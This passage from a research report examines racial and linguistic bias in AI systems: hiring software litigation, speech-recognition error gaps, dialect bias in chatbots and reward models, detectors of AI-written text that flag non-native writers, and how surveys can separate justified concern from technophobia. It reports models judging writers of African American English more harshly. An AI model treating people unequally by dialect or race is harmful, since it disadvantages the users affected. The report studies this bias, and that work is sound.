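On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them also represent everyone affected by alleged discrimination based on race, sex or disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of those 15,000 people. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

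Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs described the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason to doubt that the software caused any particular rejection, but it is weak evidence that the software treats everyone equally, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs' figures for 2024 imply about one job offer for every 13 applications made through Workday. Detecting a modest racial gap would require comparing scores by race, not just looking at a list of rejections.

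No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate against Black applicants, so the case does not count as documented harm. Mobley's suspicion about Morehouse is plausible, since Karvonen and Marks found that models can react to that college. But the models in their test favoured its graduates, and Workday's tools may work differently.

### Hope and suspicion compared with the record

Some evidence supports both the Black adults who expected AI to reduce bias in hiring and the smaller number who expected it to increase bias. Several newer language models would give Black applicants a better chance than the large employers in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment did between 2019 and 2021. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the models Wilson and Caliskan tested would not have. Applicants cannot tell which kind of model they will face, because employers seldom say what software they use or how they set it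 up.

Pew's respondents could have known little of this, because the résumé audits described here came out after the survey and 61 per cent of the public had heard nothing about AI in hiring. But Black adults had more reason than other groups to expect discrimination from employers. It was reasonable for them to hope that software would be fairer than people, and to fear that it would learn from those same people. The survey is therefore better evidence of well-founded uncertainty than of accurate knowledge of any system.

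Differences in concern between ethnic groups only partly match the documented harms. Black adults were the most sceptical about AI in hiring, and Black applicants were the most likely to apply for jobs in which pymetrics' programs put their group at a disadvantage. Asian adults were the most optimistic and were less worried than Hispanic adults, yet Asian applicants came second on that measure, well ahead of Hispanic and White applicants. The comparison is rough because Pew surveyed only Americans, while many of pymetrics' applicants lived in other countries, including India.

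Black applicants today have better reason to worry about undisclosed or untested systems than to assume that all hiring software is biased against them. Employers could address that worry by publishing selection rates by ethnicity for each job. An average across jobs would not be enough, because pymetrics' programs passed the four-fifths rule on average but failed it for jobs that together received a quarter of the applications from Black candidates.

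## Speech recognition and chatbots

People who dictate a text message can see at once whether the phone got their words right, but rejected job applicants seldom learn what the software did with their applications. Speech recognition is therefore a good case for testing whether people who experience a system's errors come to worry about it.

### Word error rates

Researchers measure the accuracy of speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's text with a careful human transcript, count the words the software replaced, left out or added, and divide the total by the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose a woman says "call my cousin Keisha after work" and her phone writes "call my cousin key show after". The software has replaced "Keisha" with "key", added "show" and left out "work". Three errors in a six-word sentence give a word error rate of 50 per cent.

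Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. They matched extracts from the two groups by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for White speakers, and all five systems had a large gap. The rate was highest for Black men, at 41 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Black women. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23 per cent of the extracts from Black speakers, compared with 1.6 per cent of those from White speakers.

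Pronunciation seems to explain most of the gap. The systems' vocabularies included at least 98 per cent of the words Black speakers used, and the gap was just as large when Black and White speakers said identical phrases. Errors also rose with the number of features of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used the most features, the median error rate was 38 per cent. In Rochester, New York, where they used the fewest, it was 20 per cent, close to the rates for White speakers in California. Only 13 people came from Rochester, but the result suggests that some Black users rarely have this problem.

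### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Newer systems make far fewer errors, but most still make more with Black speakers. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine publicly available models on about 26,500 recordings of Americans that Meta collected. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The table compares some of these results with the older ones, as percentages.

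| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple (Koenecke and colleagues) | 45 | 23 |
| Microsoft (Koenecke and colleagues) | 27 | 15 |
| Whisper large-v3 (Ginjala and colleagues) | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (Ginjala and colleagues) | 8.5 | 2.8 |

The table exaggerates the improvement because the older test used long interviews, while the newer one used short prompted recordings, which are easier to transcribe. The table also shows why a single measure of fairness can mislead. Qwen3 makes three times as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers, while Whisper large-v3's error rates for the two groups are almost equal. But Whisper's rates are close because it does badly with White speakers too, and a Black user would still get slightly fewer errors from Qwen3.

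Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, checked whether the makeup of Meta's collection could have produced the racial gap. They ran three older models on it and compared speakers who differed in only one respect, such as sex or ethnicity. An apparent gap between men and women disappeared, but the gap between Black and White speakers remained. Ginjala and colleagues describe the speakers as reading identical sentences, whereas Herron and colleagues write that the speakers spoke their commands without reading them. If the speakers chose their own words, differences in wording could still explain part of the gap.

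Progress is less certain for people who speak English with a foreign accent. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors, such as Vietnamese or Korean. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the problem look larger than it is for most speakers. But the study also found that only 12 of the 61 English tests developers had reported for these systems took any account of accents, which is a likely reason the problem persists. A developer could release a system that was worse for Vietnamese speakers than the last one without noticing.

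Some errors are also hard to spot, because a reader might not question a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 sometimes added words that speakers with Indian accents had never said. In one case, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". They also found that the model made more errors with these speakers than a much smaller version of Whisper did.

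There is less evidence on other American minorities. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial systems. They found average error rates of 23 per cent for Mexican American speakers, 21 per cent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, 20 per cent for Black speakers and 15 per cent for White speakers. However, they ran the test in 2022 with only four speakers from each group.

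Developers can reduce these gaps. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), researchers used software to pick out recordings of African American English and trained a recogniser further on them. This cut the gap in accuracy between that dialect and mainstream American English by 39 per cent.

### How users respond to the errors

*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 30 Black Americans kept a diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. They recorded short videos, answered questions after using the technology and re-created a bad experience on camera. Twenty-three said errors made them frustrated, 15 angry and 10 anxious. One man's phone had called the wrong person, and another participant's message had come out as the opposite of what they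 meant.

Most participants blamed the technology. Nine said its designers had not made it for accents or slang, and six said it didn't understand them or their way of speaking. Five blamed themselves for speaking badly or too fast. Twenty-eight of the 30 had changed how they talked to get better results, for example by speaking more clearly or avoiding slang. When the researchers asked whether they had to do this because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, 15 agreed and nine disagreed. One young woman objected, "I have to change how I speak and who I am."

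The researchers chose only people who already believed errors came from the way they spoke, so the study cannot show how common that belief is among Black users. It also had no White participants, and White users may be just as angry when a phone calls the wrong person.

For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed a more varied group of 215 people, mainly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. Just over half said they had felt excluded because of their culture, ethnicity or race. The share ranged from 44 per cent in Atlanta to 72 per cent in Tucson. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

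Half of the participants, and 80 per cent of those in Tucson, said they stopped using the technology when it failed to recognise their speech. Since all of them also reported using it regularly, many probably gave up on a particular task or device rather than voice technology altogether. The differences between cities are uncertain because Tucson had only 25 participants and the researchers recruited some of those in Atlanta at a conference of Black engineers.

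The users' explanations fit the measurements fairly well. Many in both studies thought the software failed because of their accent or dialect, as Koenecke and colleagues had found. Switching to a "white voice" should also help, because errors rose with the number of dialect features. Users who blamed slang were probably less accurate, because the systems' vocabularies contained nearly all the words Black speakers used, though unusual names may be an exception.

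Experience therefore seems to shape what people worry about, but neither study measured participants' own error rates, so nobody can check whether those with the most errors were the most worried. Experience can also lead people to blame themselves instead of the software. One Tucson participant said that when a device failed, it never occurred to them that it might need fixing. An Atlanta participant, by contrast, had noticed that people around them who were not people of colour had no trouble. Like the nursery manager in the Dutch benefits scandal, this participant could see a pattern by comparing several people.

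### Dialect bias in chatbots

Chatbots can treat people differently because of how they write. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed this with the matched-guise method, which linguists had developed to study human prejudice. In the original experiments, people heard recordings in different dialects or languages and judged the speakers' character (*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, 2026). The method works like an audit study, but varies dialect instead of names.

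Hofmann and colleagues tested language models with written text instead of recordings. They used pairs of passages with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. For example, "he a pastor" leaves out the verb in "he's a pastor", as the dialect's grammar allows. They then asked the models about the writer without mentioning race. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English and gave them harsher verdicts in imaginary trials.

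When the researchers named the writer's race, the models described Black people favourably. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the answers they like. Raters can easily spot and mark down an insult to Black people, but they are less likely to notice that a missing verb in the writer's text has made an answer slightly worse.

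Training can also favour mainstream English directly. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a program that scores possible answers in place of human raters. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that these programs generally gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American English. Users wouldn't necessarily object to this, since some might find it insulting if a chatbot imitated their dialect.

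Tests published in 2026 still find dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reports more bias when a model compares two passages than when it rates each one separately. This matters because landlords and employers usually choose between applicants. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked models for judgements about housing and found bias linked to race and the prestige of a dialect. They tested Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin as well as African American English, so the problem extends to Black people outside the United States.

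These results are consistent with the résumé audits in which several newer models favoured Black-sounding names. Companies may have adjusted how their models respond to names, which are a fairly obvious sign of race, but not how they respond to dialect. A model could then favour a Black applicant because of her name but penalise her for the way she writes. The experiments are good evidence that models treat people unequally in tests, but they do not show how often this affects who gets a flat or a job.

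### Detectors of AI-written text

Software that claims to detect AI-written text has wrongly flagged the work of many people who learned English as a second language. In a 2023 study, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

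This probably happened because many detectors flag predictable wording, which language models tend to produce but so do people with a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT substitute more sophisticated words in the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. A student who wrote an essay without AI could therefore avoid a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise it.

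It is unclear how biased AI-text detectors still are against non-native writers. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers, so the explanation for English does not hold in every language. *BAID* (2025) called research on bias in detectors "sparse" and proposed a broader test that includes dialect. In August 2026, *Style as a Confound* still described higher rates of false accusation for non-native writers as common, but it relied on studies from 2023 and 2024. A student who writes in English as a second language has good reason to worry if a university treats a detector's result as proof, though the 2023 figure may not apply to that university's detector.

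This harm is also more closely tied to language than to ethnicity. A Polish student in London may be at greater risk than a Black British classmate who grew up speaking English, so a survey that compared only ethnic groups could miss the harm.

### Why people keep using chatbots

Minority groups use chatbots at least as much as White Americans do, perhaps partly because dialect bias is, as Abdullah and Orji describe it, invisible to users. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice in dialect sees only the answer they get, not the one the chatbot would have given to the same question in standard English. Typing also avoids the problem that voice users complain about most, which is software mistranscribing their accents.

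Many people also keep using voice technology whose failures they can see, so hidden bias cannot be the whole explanation. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 76 per cent of participants were willing to provide recordings of their voices to improve the technology, and 63 per cent would pay for a version that understood their dialect better. This suggests that they found it useful. Some expected it to improve, including one who said, "I know that it will get better." The researchers warn against treating this goodwill as free labour, and one participant who offered to help wanted to be paid.

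The low stakes probably matter as well. If a phone plays the wrong song, its owner can ask again, and 83 per cent of Liang and Wassink's participants repeated themselves when the software failed. None of these studies asked people to weigh the three reasons against each other. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) points out that research on language bias has focused more on how systems perform than on how people experience them.

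Speech recognition errors matter more when someone else uses the transcript. People can repeat a misheard song request, but patients cannot correct a medical record they never see. *Decoding disparities* tested four systems on conversations between nurses and patients at home. Even the most accurate had an average error rate of 59 per cent, partly because it attributed words to the wrong speaker.

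## How surveys can tell justified concern from technophobia

People who use voice technology can name the exact mistake that annoyed them, but the questionnaires psychologists most often use to measure attitudes to AI leave no room for that detail. In the best known, Schepman and Rodway's General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (2020), respondents rate how far they agree with 20 statements. Twelve are favourable, such as "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence", and eight are unfavourable. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* quotes one of the eight, "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence". Two others are "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", quoted in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, and "Artificial intelligence is used to spy on people",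 quoted in *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*.

The statement about shivering describes a feeling, while the statement about spying makes a factual claim. A woman who agrees with the spying statement because police put cameras in her street changes her score as much as a man who agrees that he shivers. Researchers then average the eight answers, so the final score doesn't show which statement a person agreed with. *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* describes the unfavourable statements as a way to identify fear of AI, technical anxiety and concern about ethical risks, which combines technophobia and reasoned objection in one score.

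The AI Anxiety Scale by Wang and Wang, another common questionnaire, covers anxiety about learning to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse or malfunction, and humanlike robots. Respondents rate, for example, how scary they find humanoid robots. The scale doesn't cover unequal treatment, so someone who fears only that would probably get a fairly low anxiety score.

Both scales are statistically reliable, meaning that people who agree with one unfavourable statement tend to agree with the others. This does not show that their worry is well founded, because people can be consistently wrong. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) adds that the statements in the general attitudes scale are too broad to evaluate any specific type of AI. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) offers a better model. Its respondents judged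 threats from AI in named areas of use, and separately rated how "afraid", "frightened" and "anxious" they felt. Researchers can therefore distinguish people who expect harm but feel little fear from people who are afraid but expect no particular harm.

### Whether a scale works the same way in every group

Comparing the average scores of two ethnic groups makes sense only if the scale measures the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. In the usual statistical model, a person's answer to a statement depends on their underlying fear of AI:

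answer = starting point + (strength × fear) + random error

A survey statement's starting point is how much people would agree with it even if they had no fear of AI, and its strength is how much their agreement rises with each extra point of fear.

Suppose two groups are equally afraid of AI, with an average of 2 points, and the strength of the spying statement is 0.8 in both. The starting point is 1 in the first group. It is 1.6 in the second, because its members have watched police cameras go up in their streets and believe the statement whatever they feel about AI. The average answers are then 2.6 and 3.2. If three of the eight unfavourable statements have this problem, the second group's average over all eight will be about 0.2 of a point higher, and a researcher would wrongly report that this group is more afraid of AI.

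Researchers test for invariance in stages. They check first that the same statements belong together in each group, then that each statement is tied equally strongly to fear in every group (metric invariance), and then that people with the same level of fear give each statement the same average score, whichever group they belong to (scalar invariance). *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) explains that without metric invariance, some statements may mean different things to different groups. Without scalar invariance, a gap in average scores may not be a gap in fear. To test each kind of invariance after the first stage, researchers force the groups to share the same values and see how much worse the model fits the data. By a common rule, the scale passes if an index of fit that runs from 0 to 1 falls by no more than 0.01.

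Scales that measure attitudes toward AI do not always work the same way across groups. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found that its trust scale worked the same way for men and women, but only partly across nationalities. Each statement reflected trust equally strongly in every nationality, but people with the same level of trust answered some statements differently depending on their nationality. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) also found that a prototype AI anxiety scale worked the same way for men and women, but it used data simulated by a language model. Neither result shows that a scale works the same way for Black and White respondents.

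A statement that fails the test can still be useful. If Black respondents agree more than equally fearful White respondents that AI is used for spying, their answers show a specific concern that their overall scores would hide. Deleting the statement would make the scale fairer, but it would also remove the evidence that a study of justified concern needs most.

Researchers need more than one question to run these tests, but most polls ask only one about each use of AI. If members of one group choose "very concerned" more readily than other people do, a poll will exaggerate their worry. Comparing each person's answers about several uses reduces this problem, because a general readiness to say "very" affects all of that person's answers.

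### White men and the perception of risk

Researchers studying pollution and technology faced the same difficulty thirty years ago. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reported a telephone survey in which 1,512 English-speaking Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste, pesticides and alcohol. White men were the unusual group. They gave lower ratings than White women for all 25 hazards and clearly lower ratings than non-White men for 20, while non-White men and women differed clearly only on stress.

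To find out which White men were responsible, the researchers removed those with the lowest ratings, one by one, until the remaining White men matched everyone else. They removed 246 of the 616. Compared with all other respondents, these 246 were more likely to have a degree (43 against 26 per cent), to call themselves conservative (48 against 33 per cent), and to trust government and industry to manage the risks of technology (48 against 31 per cent).

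This procedure doesn't prove that White men fall into two distinct types, because removing the lowest scorers from any group with a below-average score will eventually bring it up to the average. Also, 124 women and non-White men had ratings as low as those of some of the removed men. The average gap is firmer evidence, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education, age, politics and other differences.

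Flynn and colleagues suggested that White men might see less risk because they create, control and benefit from so much of it, though their survey could not test this. A gap between two groups does not show which of them has misjudged the danger, so if Black respondents rate police facial recognition as riskier than White respondents do, either group could be closer to the truth. The same gap does not appear for AI in general, since White Americans were more negative about it than Black and Hispanic Americans in Pew's 2026 survey.

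*Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk* compared the risk Houston residents perceived with a measure of their actual exposure. Black and Hispanic residents saw a greater risk to their health from air pollution than White residents did. Once the researchers accounted for exposure to industrial and traffic pollution and for social differences, the gap between Hispanic and White residents was no longer statistically significant, but the gap between Black and White residents remained. Black residents may have been overestimating the risk, or they may have known about dangers the exposure figures left out.

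### Vulnerability and identity

Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2003), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, tested whether people who feel vulnerable see more danger. They analysed a 1997–98 survey of 1,192 Americans, with extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. About half of non-White respondents said they often felt discriminated against, compared with about a fifth of White respondents. People who felt this way rated all 19 hazards as riskier than others did. A broader measure of vulnerability, which also covered health, medical care and control over one's life, also predicted higher ratings but did not fully explain the differences by race and sex.

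The 19 hazards included asteroids. Discrimination may give people good reason to expect a waste dump near their homes, but it doesn't affect the chance of an asteroid strike. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect a general sense of insecurity. If people who face discrimination worry more about every use of AI, that could also partly reflect general insecurity.

Dan Kahan and colleagues offered a rival explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), based on a survey of about 1,800 Americans. They argued that people accept or dismiss claims of danger in ways that protect their values and their standing among people like themselves. On this account, a White man who believes in a clear social hierarchy and little government interference will doubt that industry is dangerous, because admitting the danger would count against the social order he prefers. The same tendency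 could lead someone on the left to exaggerate the dangers of police technology.

The vulnerability and identity explanations predict different survey results. If vulnerability matters most, people who share the same values should still differ in their concern depending on their experiences. If identity matters most, concern should depend on people's values, and those with opposing values may draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

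### Comparing one use with another

Every respondent to the British survey rated all eight uses of AI, so the survey allows a direct test of whether concern matches harm. The test is whether the gap in concern between ethnic groups is larger for police facial recognition than for driverless cars. Driverless cars have no comparable record of treating ethnic groups unequally, although some research software has been worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. The overall level of concern is a poor guide to harm, since 75 per cent of the public were concerned about driverless cars, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, nearly twice as many as were concerned about police facial recognition.

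*Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), scores each person's view from −3 to 3 by subtracting their level of concern from the benefit they saw. It then estimates how Black and Asian respondents differed from other respondents with similar politics, income, age, education and digital skills. A negative number in the table means a less favourable view. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true difference probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate.

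| | Asian respondents | Black respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | −0.39 (0.09) | −0.36 (0.16) |
| Cancer diagnosis | −0.22 (0.10) | −0.16 (0.17) |
| Welfare assessment | 0.16 (0.12) | −0.20 (0.21) |
| Loan assessment | 0.05 (0.11) | −0.03 (0.19) |
| Driverless cars | 0.25 (0.13) | 0.09 (0.22) |
| Robotic care assistants | 0.51 (0.13) | 0.18 (0.21) |
| Mental health chatbots | 0.38 (0.14) | 0.47 (0.23) |
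| Large language models | 0.28 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.19) |

Police facial recognition is the only use of AI that both groups clearly view less favourably than other respondents do. If technophobia explained the ethnic gap, both groups would view every use less favourably.

The comparison with driverless cars is less certain for Black respondents than for Asian respondents. The difference between Black respondents' two estimates is 0.45, with a margin of error of about 0.53, so chance could explain it. For Asian respondents the difference is 0.64 and the margin about 0.31, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both margins are calculated as if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, but the errors are probably related because the same people rated both uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute has published the raw data needed to calculate the exact margins.

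Survey results also depend on what the analysis adjusts for. The Ada Lovelace Institute's own analysis, which found no clear difference for Black respondents, adjusted for sex, awareness of each use, and whether people think technology makes society better, but not for politics. People may think worse of technology because a particular system has treated them badly, so adjusting for that opinion could hide part of a real effect.

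Seventy-one per cent of Black respondents were concerned about AI that assesses benefit claims, compared with 59 per cent of the public. But after Sippy and colleagues adjusted for income and other differences, the remaining gap in overall view could have been due to chance. Black respondents may have been more concerned because more of them had low incomes, and having a low income would still be a good reason to care how the system works.

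### Political orientation

The British public's views on police facial recognition differ more by politics than by ethnicity. Sippy and colleagues compared the most authoritarian third of respondents, who put more weight on order and obedience, with the most libertarian third. On the scale from −3 to 3, the authoritarian third gave facial recognition an average of 1.6 and the libertarian third 0.7. The right-wing third gave it 1.5 and the left-wing third 0.8. The left-wing and right-wing thirds gave driverless cars the same average.

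Similar differences appear in what people fear. Twenty-five per cent of the libertarian group worried that police facial recognition would discriminate, compared with 9 per cent of the authoritarian group. This fits Kahan's theory, since people may be judging the technology by whether they approve of strong policing. But those on the left may also have read more about the software's errors, and the survey did not measure what people knew.

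Politics cannot explain the whole ethnic gap, because the estimates in the table already compare people with similar political views. But the adjustment is imperfect, because two people can give the same answers about redistribution and obedience and still disagree about whether racism is common. That belief probably has more bearing on what they think of police cameras.

### Experience of discrimination

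Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people about uses of AI and about their experience of discrimination. About half judged AI in five jobs (lawyer, primary school teacher, IT support specialist, benefits interviewer and telemarketer), and the rest judged five health and diet tools for personal use. For each one, participants said whether it should be developed and whether they would use it.

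People who had faced frequent discrimination were less likely to want AI developed for the five jobs. On a scale where "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as −1, their average was 0.36 lower (standard error 0.18), which corresponds to 18 percentage points fewer people saying yes. The true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 36 points. Discrimination had no clear effect on whether people would use these systems or on their views of the health tools. After adjustment for discrimination and other differences, Black participants were about as accepting as White participants.

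This is weak evidence that discrimination leads to concern about AI. The researchers tested many personal characteristics, so one or two could have appeared to matter by chance. The job questions also described AI doing work that people now do, and someone who has faced discrimination may be more afraid of losing a job than of an unfair decision.

In a German survey reported in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), 488 people read a story in which a landlord and a tenant consult AI about a dispute and a court then uses AI to settle it. Neither experience of discrimination nor views on the fairness of the German legal system predicted whether participants thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Those who thought AI was fair were more accepting. But most participants had seldom faced discrimination, and the story did not indicate that either party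 belonged to a minority.

Questions about discrimination can also miss some people's experiences. *Race and other sociodemographic categories are differentially linked to multiple dimensions* reports that African American men describe more discrimination than African American women do, but warns that standard questions may not cover the discrimination women face. A survey that used those questions could underestimate how much discrimination contributes to concern about facial recognition among Black women, the group with the most false matches in the British laboratory test.

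Surveys also need to measure knowledge carefully. Mun and colleagues found that people who knew more about the ethics of AI were less accepting of it, while those who used generative AI more often were more accepting. A survey that combined the two in one measure of "AI literacy" might find no effect, even though both are related to acceptance. To test whether concern is well informed, researchers should ask what people know about the particular system, including whether they have heard of any errors.

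### Whether to adjust for distrust

Suppose a survey finds that 60 per cent of Black respondents and 40 per cent of White respondents worry about police facial recognition. In both groups, 70 per cent of those who distrust the police are worried, compared with 30 per cent of those who trust them. But three-quarters of Black respondents distrust the police, compared with a quarter of White respondents. The 20-point gap disappears when a researcher compares people with the same level of trust.

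Distrust of the police may have given the Black respondents a special reason to worry. It is a good reason if officers have repeatedly stopped them without cause, because officers who treat people unfairly can misuse even accurate software. Adjusting for distrust therefore removes a legitimate ground for concern along with any prejudice against the police.

Adjusting for trust is still useful for choosing a remedy. In this example, people with the same level of trust were equally worried whatever their ethnicity, so a police force probably would not close the gap by buying fairer software, but it might by stopping fewer innocent people. Researchers should publish the gap with and without the adjustment, and treat the difference as concern that comes through distrust, without calling it irrational.

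Surveys should also find out where the distrust comes from by asking whether the police have stopped the respondent or a relative, and what happened. Questions about trust in the police should come first or in an earlier interview, because someone who has just answered ten questions about false matches may say they trust the police less.

The same problem may affect the German study, in which Kieslich and colleagues adjusted for how fair people thought AI was. If discrimination makes people doubt that AI will be fair, and this doubt makes them less accepting of it, the adjustment would have hidden the effect the researchers were looking for.

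### How many people a survey needs

The British survey found that 57 per cent of its 198 Black respondents were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39 per cent of the public. For a simple random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. Here that is 6.9 percentage points, so the true figure for Black people is probably between 50 and 64 per cent, still well above the figure for the public.

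Weighting makes the real margin of error wider. Researchers count some answers more than others to make the sample match the population, so the result depends more on fewer people. If weighting increased the variance by half, a sample of 198 respondents would be only as precise as an unweighted sample of 132, and the margin would be about 8.5 points.

Splitting the group by gender makes the estimates even less precise. With 99 Black men and 99 Black women, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 14 points before weighting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, a survey would need about 390 of each before weighting, or nearly 1,200 Black respondents in total after allowing for the same loss of precision from weighting.

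British survey companies would struggle to supply that many respondents. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted at least 380 from each minority group and considered nine providers, but the panel it chose had only 353 Black members. The institute invited all of them, and 198 took part.

Researchers can recruit more minority respondents by sampling areas where many of them live, but this can skew the sample. Satterfield and colleagues drew their extra Black respondents from districts where more than 80 per cent of residents were Black. Only about 13 per cent of Black Americans lived in these districts, and their experiences of pollution or the police may be quite different from those of people in mixed areas.

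### A survey that could separate the explanations

A British survey could recruit 1,200 Black, 1,200 Asian and 1,200 White adults from randomly chosen addresses and interview them by telephone, in several languages. It would sample more addresses in areas with large minority populations but include every kind of area. Researchers would interview the same people again a year later to see whether their concern had changed after a scandal involving AI or the repair of a faulty system.

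The first interview would begin with questions about trust in the police, experience of discrimination and police stops, political views, and general attitudes to technology. Respondents would then say in their own words what, if anything, worried them about police use of facial recognition software. Asking this before showing a list of possible harms would keep the list from influencing their answers.

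Next they would rate four things:

- police using software to search for a suspect's face
- police officers comparing photographs by eye
- a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face
- driverless cars

The first two involve the police, with and without software. The phone uses similar technology without the police, and the cars use a different kind of AI. For each, respondents would answer several questions about how likely particular harms are and how afraid they feel, which would allow a test of measurement invariance. Respondents would also rate the risk both to themselves and to the public. Flynn and colleagues asked only about the public and suspected that this had made the racial gap look smaller.

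Researchers would then run an experiment, randomly dividing each ethnic group into three sets of 400 people. The first set would receive no figures about the software. The second would read that a laboratory test at a strict setting produced no false matches for any ethnic group. The third would read the unequal false match rates that the same test found at the looser threshold of 0.80. Both descriptions are true of the software the National Physical Laboratory tested, so researchers would not have to invent results. Everyone would see the full findings afterwards, including the suspects the strict setting missed.

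Some people will not believe reassuring figures. Half of those who received figures would therefore also learn that the Home Office had commissioned the test. If this made the strict setting less reassuring, the obstacle would be distrust of the government rather than dislike of the software.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the gap in concern between Black and White respondents. The same comparisons would apply to Asian respondents.

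| Explanation | Where the gap appears | What reduces it | Effect of the laboratory figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technophobia | All three uses of software, but not officers working by eye | Comparing people with similar attitudes to technology | Little change |
| Institutional distrust | Both police methods, but not phones or cars | Comparing people with similar trust in the police | Little change, or disbelief if the Home Office paid |
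| Concern about unequal errors | Mainly police software | Comparing people who know equally much about its errors | Smaller gap at the strict setting than at the looser one |
| General vulnerability | All four, and unrelated dangers such as floods | Comparing people who feel equally secure | Little change |
| Cultural identity | Mainly the police methods, which divide left and right | Comparing people with similar values | Reactions differ by values more than by ethnicity |

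The results would probably support more than one explanation. For example, if Black respondents were 20 points more worried than White respondents about police software and 12 points more worried about officers working by eye, distrust of the police could account for most of the gap and the software for the rest. The experiment could also miss small effects. With 400 people in each set, the gap would have to change by at least about 14 points for the experiment to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change.

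If concern rose among those who read about the looser setting, that would show only that people respond to evidence they are given. To learn whether their existing worries were justified, researchers would have to look at the reasons people gave at the start. They could also ask what would change participants' minds, as Mun and colleagues did. In that study, 53 per cent of answers mentioned how well the system worked. Other participants gave reasons that better performance would not address, such as the belief that "human interaction is better" than AI. A survey should record such moral objections separately from technophobia and fear of errors.

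Coders who did not know a respondent's ethnicity could compare each reason for fearing AI with documented harms. If someone said only that the police had always treated his family badly, the interviewer would need to ask what had happened.
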